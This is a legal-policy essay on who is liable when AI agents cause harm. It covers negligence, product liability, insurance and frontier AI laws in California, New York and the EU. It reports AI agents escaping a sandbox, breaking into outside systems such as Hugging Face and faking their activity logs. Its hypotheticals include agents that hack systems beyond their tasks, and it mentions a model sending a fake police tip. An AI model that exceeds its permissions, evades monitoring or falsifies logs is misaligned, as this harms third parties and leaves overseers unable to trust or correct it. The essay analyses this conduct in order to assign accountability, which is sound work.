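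When a developer releases a model that anyone can download, users can remove its safeguards. A jury would have to decide whether safeguards that are easy to remove were ever reasonable.

The bill's third part would let both the US attorney general and state attorneys general bring cases against operators and developers who commit, attempt or conspire to commit hacking offences under the CFAA. Federal prosecutors normally decide whether to charge a federal crime, so the states' new power would matter most if the Justice Department were unwilling to act. It might also expose a company to several prosecutors with different views of what counts as a reasonable safeguard.

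News reports disagreed about whether the bill had been introduced. On 1 October, Graham (2026) wrote in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that the senators had introduced it. The next day, LaCasse wrote in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that they planned to. In mid-October it was still only a proposal. Hawley's position conflicted with that of President Trump and much of his own party, and several Republicans at the hearing were more worried about falling behind China.

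### Prosecutors and regulators

As of 13 October, no prosecutor had brought criminal charges over the intrusions, according to Mills. In June the president had ordered the Justice Department to prioritize cases in which people use AI agents to get data unlawfully. That should help against criminals who direct an agent at a victim, because the person giving the instructions has the intent the crime requires, but it does not help when nobody gave such instructions.

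Hugging Face has cooperated with OpenAI's investigation. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, publicly asked OpenAI for the agents' records and for $100 million of computing power for cyber defence (Ticong, 2026, *Hugging Face CEO Asks OpenAI for Agent Traces, $100M Compute*). Hugging Face had detected the attack and reconstructed thousands of the agents' actions, but it still needed OpenAI's records to see why they had acted as they did. The organizations that Anthropic contacted might never have learned of the intrusions if Anthropic had not told them. The risk was hidden because the evidence was mostly in OpenAI's and Anthropic's own logs.

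Regulators can demand such records without first proving a crime. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an inquiry into OpenAI's incidents on 30 September, the day of the Senate hearing. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, had begun its own investigation during the summer. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News. It reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

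The FTC is relying on its general power over unfair or deceptive business practices, which does not require proof that a company meant to hack anyone. A company deceives consumers if it misleads them about something that matters to their choices, so a false promise about how securely it tests its models might be deceptive. A practice is unfair if it causes consumers substantial harm that they cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. Because Hugging Face is a business, an unfairness case would be easier if the agents had directly harmed its users. The FTC cannot imprison anyone, and for a first violation of the general rule it usually obtains an order about future conduct, with fines if the company disobeys.

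## Civil claims for harm done by AI agents

A company may escape a hacking charge because nobody intended its agents to break in, but most civil claims do not require proof of intent. Eastland (2026) writes in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that the Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new safety rules, and that this approach will lead to disputes over who pays.

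Suppose a furniture shop uses an AI agent to book deliveries. The agent runs on another company's model, and the shop has told it to ask before doing anything unusual. When a trucking company's booking page goes down, the agent finds a leaked password online, uses it to enter the company's internal system and corrupts its schedule. The trucking company spends $40,000 restoring the data and loses $200,000 of business while its trucks stand idle. Its customers lose another $1 million because their goods arrive late. The trucking company has no contract with the shop or the model's developer.

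### Negligence

The trucking company's most natural claim is negligence. The company must show that the shop or the developer owed it a duty of care and breached that duty, causing a foreseeable kind of harm.

American law generally requires people to take care not to damage a stranger's property, but it usually doesn't require them to protect strangers from purely financial loss. The customers would therefore probably recover nothing. The trucking company's claim for $240,000 depends on whether corrupted data counts as damaged property, and American courts have disagreed about this in insurance cases. A federal court in Arizona held in 2000 that computers had suffered physical damage when they lost their programming, but a federal appeals court held in 2003 that data and software were not tangible property. Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that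 courts should extend the duty of care to economic injury when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would. A break-in with a stolen password seems to fit that description.

More than 20 Singaporean lawyers, academics and officials discussed a similar case for *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a paper from Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA. In it, Alice asks an agent to sign her up at midnight for a popular class, but the file with her details is offline. The agent hacks the cloud company that stores the file and exposes other customers' documents. In its written reasoning, the agent notes that it would normally ask Alice first, but that she is asleep and the class may fill up. The group agreed that carelessness could foreseeably cause damage. It was less sure that the agent's supplier had a close enough relationship with the cloud company to owe it a duty, since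 the same reasoning might create a duty to everyone.

If there is a duty, a judge may ask whether a precaution would have cost less than the expected loss it would have prevented. Suppose the shop could have had an employee approve every login to an outside system, at a cost of $1,500 a year. If this would have removed a 1% yearly chance of a $240,000 loss, it was worth $2,400 a year and the shop was negligent to skip it. If the chance was only 0.5%, approval was worth $1,200 and the shop was not negligent. The shop is unlikely to know the chance. The developer can test how often its model breaks rules, but it doesn't know what access each customer has given the model.

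The Singapore group therefore asked what each party controlled:

| Party | What it controls | What reasonable care might include |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training, safety tests, built-in limits | Training the model to follow instructions and avoid illegal acts, and disclosing known weaknesses |
| Maker of the agent's tools | What the tools can do and who may use them | Blocking websites known to be harmful |
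| Company that builds the agent | Permissions, standing instructions, choice of tools | Testing for unsafe behaviour and letting users approve actions |
| User | The task and how closely to watch | Asking for confirmation of risky steps |
| Victim | Its own security | Ordinary protection against hackers |

A defendant pays only for kinds of harm that it could reasonably have foreseen, but it does not need to have foreseen exactly how the harm would happen. IMDA gives the example of a trading agent that steals from other people's accounts. Its owner may not have expected theft but should have expected that the agent could lose people money. But the group thought that hacking by a personal assistant might be too abnormal to foresee. It finished its discussions in May 2026, before the big AI companies disclosed hacking by their agents. A developer would now find it hard to argue that such hacking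 was unforeseeable.

The trucking company must also prove that better care would probably have prevented the damage. Alice had already told her agent to ask first, so a clearer instruction might have made no difference. The agent's written reasoning is useful evidence, but it may not accurately describe how the model reached its decision.

Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, would borrow the loss-of-chance rule from medical malpractice. A victim would receive the value of the harm multiplied by the probability that the defendant's carelessness caused it, which someone would still have to estimate. If that probability was 30%, the trucking company would get $72,000 of its $240,000. Under the usual rule it would get nothing, because 30% is less than an even chance.

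According to Yao's *Acting with AI* (2026), a company cannot escape liability in California just by saying that its AI acted autonomously. It can still argue that it took reasonable care. The trucking company would have a good claim if the shop had let the agent log in anywhere without checks, or if the developer had known of the danger and kept quiet. If both had been careful, the negligence claim would fail.

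### Is an agent a product?

Victims can sometimes win a product liability claim without proving carelessness, but American courts traditionally applied product liability to physical goods. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother bring product claims over the design of Character Technologies' chatbot app after her son's suicide. The family settled in January 2026, according to the litigation newsletter Mealey's (2026), so no appeals court reviewed the ruling. Mealey's also reports that OpenAI, in a case about a shooting at Florida State University, argues that product liability cannot apply to ChatGPT's communication. That argument would be weaker for the shop's agent, because corrupting a schedule is an action rather than communication.

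If courts treated the agent as a product, the trucking company would still have to identify a defect. A manufacturer is liable for a manufacturing defect, such as a cracked wheel, however careful it was. For a design defect, the victim usually has to show that the manufacturer could reasonably have made the product safer, which is close to proving negligence. *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (Herbosch, 2025) explains that courts would usually treat harmful behaviour learned in training as a design defect. Herbosch proposes counting poor training data as a manufacturing defect instead. This would help a victim who could point to the bad data, but some members of the Singapore group warned that nobody can say definitively how much data proper training requires or how varied it must be.

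In England, strict product liability generally applies only when AI is part of a physical product, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). The trucking company's product claim would therefore fail there.

### An employee who is not a person

If a human clerk had broken into the system to book the delivery, the shop might well have had to pay even if it had supervised the clerk carefully. This rule, called vicarious liability, does not extend to an AI agent, because an agent is not a legal person and so cannot commit a wrong for which the shop would be liable. A shop that replaces its clerk with an agent may therefore owe strangers less, even if the danger to them is the same.

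The law makes exceptions for some victims. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that a hospital must ensure that its patients receive safe treatment, and would probably be liable if its AI harmed one. The trucking company has no such relationship with the shop.

Yao suggests adapting the employment rules anyway. An employer is usually not liable for what an employee does after leaving assigned work to pursue private business. Yao would use the agent's logs to find where it left the authorized task, and then consider strict product liability for what it did afterwards. This approach suits an agent that abandons its task completely, but it is harder to apply to the shop's agent, which was still trying to book a delivery.

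An insurer suing OpenAI in Chicago over ChatGPT's alleged unlicensed practice of law disputes the company's claim that ChatGPT is merely a tool. According to Mealey's, the insurer argues that OpenAI's comments after a hacking incident show that the program pursued its own goals. But a maker's intent may be harder to prove if its program has goals the maker does not share.

### Contracts and disclaimers

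Contract law would do little for the trucking company, because usually only the parties to a contract can enforce it. It matters more to the shop, which may try to recover from the developer any damages it has to pay. If the developer's terms limit its liability to one year's fees and the shop pays $500 a month, the shop could recover at most $6,000 of a $240,000 judgment. The Singapore group worried that every company in the chain would disclaim responsibility until the user carried all the risk.

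Contract law also decides whether an agent's deals bind its user. Yao describes a man who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He said he could not pay that much, and eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

In Quoine v B2C2 (2020), a Singapore court enforced cryptocurrency trades that a program had made at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine argued that the trades were an obvious mistake, but the majority of the judges asked what B2C2's programmer had known when writing the software. This test works less well for an AI agent, which may make choices that no programmer considered.

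### What courts have decided so far

In *Visible to the Court*, Yu and Hutson (2026) looked for American federal court opinions that discussed AI. They found 727 that mentioned it in the first ten pages and removed 168 in which it was not central to the dispute. They developed categories by reading samples, then used GPT-5 to classify most of the rest.

| Main subject | Opinions |
|---|---|
| Use of AI in the lawsuit itself, such as AI-written filings | 217 |
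| Intellectual property | 135 |
| Consumer protection | 86 |
| Data protection | 43 |
| Harmful conduct, including negligence | 38 |
| Discrimination and fairness | 22 |
| Competition | 18 |
| Total | 559 |

Yu and Hutson compared these opinions with a public database of AI incidents. About 26% of the incidents involved safety failures or other limitations of AI systems, a category with no clear counterpart among the opinions. Yu and Hutson conclude that federal cases depend less on where AI does harm than on which harms existing law recognizes. The comparison is suggestive, but many of the incidents may not have caused an injury that justified a lawsuit. State courts also hear most American negligence cases, and many disputes settle before a judge writes an opinion. The 38 opinions therefore can't show how many victims went uncompensated.

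Courts have been fairly willing to hold companies responsible for what their chatbots say. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries. Google had argued that users know they should check AI output, according to Schneier's *AI and Liability* (2026). However, a judge in Georgia had ruled for OpenAI in a 2025 defamation case, partly because ChatGPT warned users that it made mistakes. These cases came from different countries and involved different facts, so the rulings do not yet strictly conflict.

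In 2024, the federal judge in Mobley v. Workday let a job applicant sue Workday, which makes hiring software, for discrimination. The judge accepted that Workday could be the employers' agent because they had handed over part of their hiring to it. The potential legal agent was the company rather than its software, so the ruling does not make software an employee.

Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following Florida in June, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. These suits may show whether companies have to pay for false assurances about safety, but they will not decide what an agent's owner owes a stranger whom the agent harms.

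### Two official opinions

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-backed panel of judges, lawyers and academics, published a legal statement on 7 July 2026. According to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the Taskforce found that English law can generally deal with harm from AI without a special regime. It thought a developer or user would very probably be liable for an AI's autonomous acts unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Developers of general-purpose models would be less exposed to liability when customers used them in unforeseeable or poorly tested ways. The statement does not bind judges, but Pinsent Masons, in *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, expects it to be influential because there have been few cases.

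Most of the Singapore group also thought that existing law could handle many cases. The group was more worried about proof than the British panel, which considered the difficulties of proving fault in AI no different in kind from problems that courts already face. Some Singapore members thought these difficulties were far worse than in ordinary cases, while others believed that courts could deal with them by developing their usual methods.

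The British panel is confident that a judge could reach an answer, but a victim might not be able to afford to bring the case. The trucking company might need experts to examine the model, the agent's instructions and thousands of logged actions to recover $240,000. If nobody was at fault, the risk of harm "lies where it falls", in the British panel's words, and both papers accept that the victim may then get nothing.

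### Small repairs or a new approach

Herbosch thinks modest changes to tort law would be enough for current AI agents. He argues that developers can usually prevent harm most cheaply and can spread the cost among their customers, but that users should share responsibility when they understand the risks. He adds that more fundamental reform may become necessary if AI keeps advancing rapidly.

Employers can control employees by rewarding good work, monitoring them and punishing misconduct. Kolt (2026) argues in *Governing AI Agents* that these methods may not work on AI agents, which act very fast, in large numbers and for reasons that people often cannot interpret. He wants new technical and legal systems that make agents' activities visible and assign liability for them.

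Liability could still be useful if Kolt is right, because a developer can respond to the threat of damages even if its software cannot. But if the shop cannot supervise its agent effectively, a court may decide that the shop did everything a reasonable shop could do. The trucking company would then lose its case against the shop because the agent was hard to control.

Christina Lee, a law professor at the University of San Diego, calls developers "shadow principals". A principal is someone on whose behalf an agent acts. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* explains that developers influence agents in ways users can't see, for example by making a shopping agent favour stores that share revenue with the developer. Lee would adapt agency law's duties, such as loyalty, to cover developers. That would help the shop if the developer had secretly steered its agent,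 but it would help the trucking company less, because a duty of loyalty mainly protects the person the agent serves.

Stanciuc reported Gabriel Weil's warning that nobody may be liable for some harm. Weil is right about cases where everyone was careful. Herbosch's proposed changes would only partly close this gap, because a claim for loss of chance still requires a careless defendant, and his broader idea of a manufacturing defect requires bad training data.

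### Liability without fault

Strict liability would let victims claim compensation without proving that a company was at fault. The Singapore group considered making several companies jointly responsible, so that a victim could claim from any of them and the companies would divide the cost among themselves. Alternatively, one company could pay the victim first and recover the money from the others, as British insurers can after a self-driving car crash.

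Some members objected that strict liability would discourage care by treating careful developers the same as careless ones. This is mostly wrong, because a careful developer should cause fewer accidents and therefore pay less. Their concern about users is better founded, because the shop would have less reason to limit what its agent could do if it never had to pay. They also feared that firms would not accept unlimited liability for general-purpose agents. One answer was to cap damages, as the Warsaw treaty did for airlines.

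Members of the US Congress have proposed several changes to liability law. On 7 October 2026 Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties such as the trucking company to sue AI developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The AI LEAD Act would let people sue developers over defective designs and missing warnings (Leake & Andersson, *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*). That would largely settle whether AI can be a product. A Senate draft goes further by allowing strict liability claims that cover property damage, but it would also preempt state AI rules (Barnes & Thornburg, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*).

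The European Union's new Product Liability Directive is already law, and member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and applies to products sold after that date. Under the directive, courts can order a company to disclose evidence. They can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

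The trucking company would get nothing under the directive, because only individuals can claim and data used for professional purposes is excluded. If the agent had erased someone's family photographs, that person could claim. The EU also considered a rule for AI cases that would presume a causal link once the victim had proved fault. That rule might have helped businesses, but the EU abandoned the proposal.

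### Who could pay

The shop's ordinary insurance would probably not cover the corrupted schedule, because under standard American liability policies, electronic data is not tangible property. Insurers have also begun to exclude claims involving AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a wider exclusion, which applies to almost any use of AI, for some of its professional and directors' policies.

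Other insurers sell cover for AI. Munich Re has insured companies against poorly performing AI since 2018. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering policies through Lloyd's of London that pay for some lawsuits by customers and third parties, but only if the AI has performed worse than expected. These policies might not cover a break-in by an agent that had always been slightly prone to them.

The largest developers could easily pay the trucking company. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, although one person familiar with the policy said the figure was much lower. Anthropic agreed that year to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' copyright claims. But a $240,000 judgment might bankrupt a small shop, so there is already a realistic risk that a business using agents will cause a loss it cannot pay for.

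It would take a very large accident to produce claims that a developer could not pay. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that it cost the largest American companies $5.4 billion, 18 times OpenAI's reported insurance cover. A rich developer might pay such a sum from its own funds, but a start-up could not.

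Weil proposed in 2024 that courts use punitive damages, which go beyond compensating the victim, to make developers pay in advance for the risk of disasters they could not afford. Suppose careless testing creates a 1% chance of a $1 million intrusion and a 1 in 100,000 chance of a $100 billion disaster, and the developer could pay only $10 billion. The $90 billion it could not pay adds $900,000 to the expected harm. To charge the developer for that, a court would have to add $90 million in punitive damages for each $1 million intrusion. These would be 90 times the victim's compensation, and the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional.

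## Special rules for frontier AI, made and proposed

California, New York and the European Union have laws written for the most capable AI models. These laws mostly require developers to publish safety plans and report dangers, and leave compensation to general law. Members of Congress want federal rules, while the White House would rather rely on lawsuits.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires each of these larger companies to write, publish and follow its own framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks, protecting its models from theft and responding to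 incidents.

With each new model, the company must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and say to what extent outside testers took part. It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. It may not punish employees who work on these risks if they report serious dangers to the attorney general.

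A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading control, or acting with "no meaningful human oversight" to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it.

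SB 53's clause about acts without human oversight describes what AI agents do, though the law does not mention them by name. Officials do not have to find a person who intended a cyberattack, so the law avoids the difficulty that makes hacking charges against AI companies weak. However, it regulates only developers, so a shop that gives its agent too much freedom has no duties under it.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company that meets the revenue threshold.

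Ziosi and colleagues explain the thinking behind SB 53 in *Trust but Verify* (2026). Rules made too early might entrench bad policies, while rules made too late might leave the public exposed. The state therefore lets companies, which hold much of the expertise, design their own precautions, and then checks their claims. This partly answers Dickinson's objection that lawmakers know too little to write detailed rules, but officials can check a company's claims only if they receive enough information.

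### The attack that nobody had to report

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. But Mission Local reported that Jonathan Snow, a senior official at the office, told state lawmakers on 10 August that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents "did not meet the threshold".

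SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and does harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

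Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and no known loss came close to $1 billion, so only the clause on deception could have applied. It might have applied because investigators found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. The law excludes deception only during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, but that test measured hacking.

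The answer therefore depends on whether the faked logs showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which is debatable. Snow also testified before late August, when the outside investigators reported, so he may not have known about the logs.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, says his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. That bill would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Wiener was running for Congress when he said this, so he had an interest in being right. An audit might have missed the flaw that let the agents out, although it would have given someone outside OpenAI a reason to look for it.

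In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had rejected, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting recommendations came out on 18 November, but SB 53 remains the law. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) proposes minimum standards set by the state, independent testing both during training and after release, and wider incident reporting. The state could also order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI that designs its own successors.

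### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad duties without enough detail. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes how the legislature then brought it closer to California's law. Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026.

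Under the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the regulator's costs. The statement mainly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, so the requirement is more like registration than a licence that officials grant on the merits. It resembles the American radio licences of 1912, which the Secretary of Commerce could not refuse. The state opened its registration website on 10 November (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026), and a week later the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

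New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident but defines the term the same way California does. On Snow's reading, the Hugging Face attack would not count in New York either. OpenAI connected the attack to its own test on 20 July. If the attack had counted, the company would have had until 23 July to report it in New York and until 4 August in California.

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 reaches further. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider must then test the model, reduce the risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents, which include serious harm to property. The Act has no separate rules for agents, but officials deciding whether a model poses systemic risk can consider its autonomy and the tools it can use.

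| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026; models already on sale in August 2025 have until August 2027 |
| Main duties fall on | Developers with revenue above $500 million and a model that took over 10²⁶ operations to train | The same | Providers of models that took over 10²⁵ operations to train |
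| Must publish | Safety framework, and summaries of risk assessments for each new model | The same | Summary of training data; most safety documents go only to officials |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | "Without undue delay" |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

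A company with €20 billion in revenue could owe €600 million in Europe, the only one of the three fines likely to matter to it. A voluntary code accompanying the Act also calls for companies to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days. But the Act generally excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market. OpenAI's test used both GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased model, so it is uncertain how far the Act covered the test.

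In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, while leaving the duties for general-purpose models in place.

### The White House's case for liability

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that "the best way to guarantee safety is that the creators are liable". According to Stanciuc, David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, also argues that existing liability law works better than new rules. Shavell's point that firms often know their own risks better than officials do partly supports this view.

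President Donald Trump and his allies also worry about competition. House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress should "not smother American innovation". Trump wrote that China's leader had promised not to stand in AI's way, and that Google wanted to build a huge plant in Finland because American permits were too hard to get. He called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

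The administration has mostly asked for cooperation rather than new statutes. In June Trump signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, and in September AI companies made commitments that he called "morally binding". Courts cannot enforce a moral obligation, but the Federal Trade Commission might treat a broken public promise as deceptive.

On 9 October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents with their models and repair any harm. Anthropic had just disclosed that its models had sent a fake tip to the police during testing. The group warned that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated", but its demand did not create a legal duty like those in the state laws. The demand also somewhat weakens the case for relying on lawsuits, because officials would have had less reason to make it if they had expected lawsuits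 to bring incidents to light.

### The bills in Congress

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would require large developers to publish frameworks much like those California requires, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. For three years, it would also preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on how people use or deploy them (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)).

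Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and state attorneys general could still enforce the federal standards. Brad Carson, president of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft would turn a minimum standard into a "federal ceiling". His objection matters for AI agents because most of the known intrusions happened during tests. A state rule on how developers test their models could count as regulating development, so California might have to wait until the three years were over to fix the gap that the Hugging Face attack exposed.

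On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the same project. Unlike SB 53, the bill would let officials decide what a company's safety framework must contain. An under secretary at the Commerce Department would write the minimum requirements and evaluate incident reports. The very largest developers would have to hire independent, government-licensed verifiers to assess their safety measures continually. State attorneys general could also choose to receive the incident reports, according to Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*.

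That day Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill to require a "kill switch" for the most powerful models. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or limit a model in certain emergencies, including a loss of control. A company that ignored the order could owe up to $20 million a day (Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026)). This power is useful only if someone notices the emergency, and OpenAI's monitoring raised no alarm until the attack on Hugging Face was over.

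Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a broader bill. It would create a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain unsafe models, and companies could challenge its decisions in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. The senators had published no text by mid-September, and negotiators were still arguing over who should run the safety tests, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

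A duty of care is a familiar idea from negligence law, but a power to block a product before it has hurt anyone is closer to how governments license medicines. The draft may still do little about break-ins, such as an agent stealing a company's data, because Cruz has said the talks concern biological and nuclear threats.

Other bills deal with hacking by agents (the AI Agent Accountability Act) and claims by injured third parties (the CLAIM Act). Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December.

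### Is the industry asking to be protected?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies, and a government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

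Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the industry was seeking rules for its own benefit, as Stigler's theory predicts and as some railway executives did. The suspicion is reasonable. Tests and resident evaluators cost a rich company proportionately less than a small one, and Anthropic would help to shape any rules it had asked for. OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047 but called for a stronger SB 53 after their agents' attack, when they had good reason to look cooperative.

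But the waiting period would mainly restrain whoever had the strongest model, and give competitors time to catch up. The state laws also exempt companies with revenue below $500 million from most duties, whereas Stigler expected established firms to seek rules that kept newcomers out. Trump's objection is hard to reconcile with Sacks's. In September the president asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for rules that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy", but companies would have little reason to capture a regulator to get such rules.

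### What outsiders learn only from the companies

In July KQED pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have disclosed that their models had escaped containment. It added that Google DeepMind, Meta and others had not necessarily avoided similar events. By the end of September, Meta and Google had confirmed intrusions of their own. This is good evidence of hidden risk, although nobody outside the companies can say how many cases remain unknown.

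Outsiders discover some incidents themselves, as Hugging Face did, but Hugging Face learned whose agents were involved only when OpenAI said so. OpenAI also chose which outsiders could investigate and what they could ask. Mission Local reports that the investigators could examine the period from 26 June to 13 July, while Fortune reported a period of one week. The investigators agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had handled the problem, which are the questions a court would ask in a negligence case.

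SB 53 would not fill this gap even if more incidents qualified. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the state will publish only anonymized totals, starting in 2027. Officials may pass a report to other agencies, but the Act does not require anyone to tell the victim. A company whose records an agent had copied might never find out that it had a claim.

Britain's railway law of 1840 let officials demand a report of every accident that injured anyone. An equivalent rule for AI agents would require a report whenever a model enters someone else's computer without permission. The Office of Emergency Services has said that SB 53 is not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. This rule would be narrower than that and would probably not produce a flood of trivial reports, since Anthropic found only four serious incidents when it searched its own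 records.

### Who has power over a model

Illinois has a frontier AI law that takes effect in 2027. Like the California and New York laws, it deals with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A developer can therefore use the same documents to meet much of what each state requires, which makes the patchwork of state laws less burdensome than it sounds. The states also have more power here than they had over interstate railway rates after the Wabash ruling, since California and New York already regulate companies that do business nationwide.

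States have more difficulty sharing what they know. An agent can attack companies in several states, but its developer reports only to those that require it. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests sending confidential reports to other states through a platform that financial regulators already use. Those states would then have the information, but any without a frontier AI law would gain no new power to act on it.

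The federal government has stopped a model before, though clumsily. In June the Commerce Department restricted foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month. The department had used an export law to deal with a safety problem, so its order covered only foreign users, although an American could have exploited the same weakness.

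Cases that cross borders are also harder to pursue. When OpenAI's agents used the German wiki, the victim was in Germany and most of the evidence was in OpenAI's own records. American officials can investigate OpenAI, but they would have much less power over a foreign developer whose agents broke into a hospital in Ohio.

Regulators have the least power over models that anyone can download. Wiener says countless such models are already available, many from overseas. SB 53 applies to a developer that has used, or intends to use, 10²⁶ operations to train a model, so someone who downloads a model and removes its safeguards would normally have no duties under the law. An emergency shutdown order would not help much, because the developer can switch off its own servers but not the copies on other people's computers.
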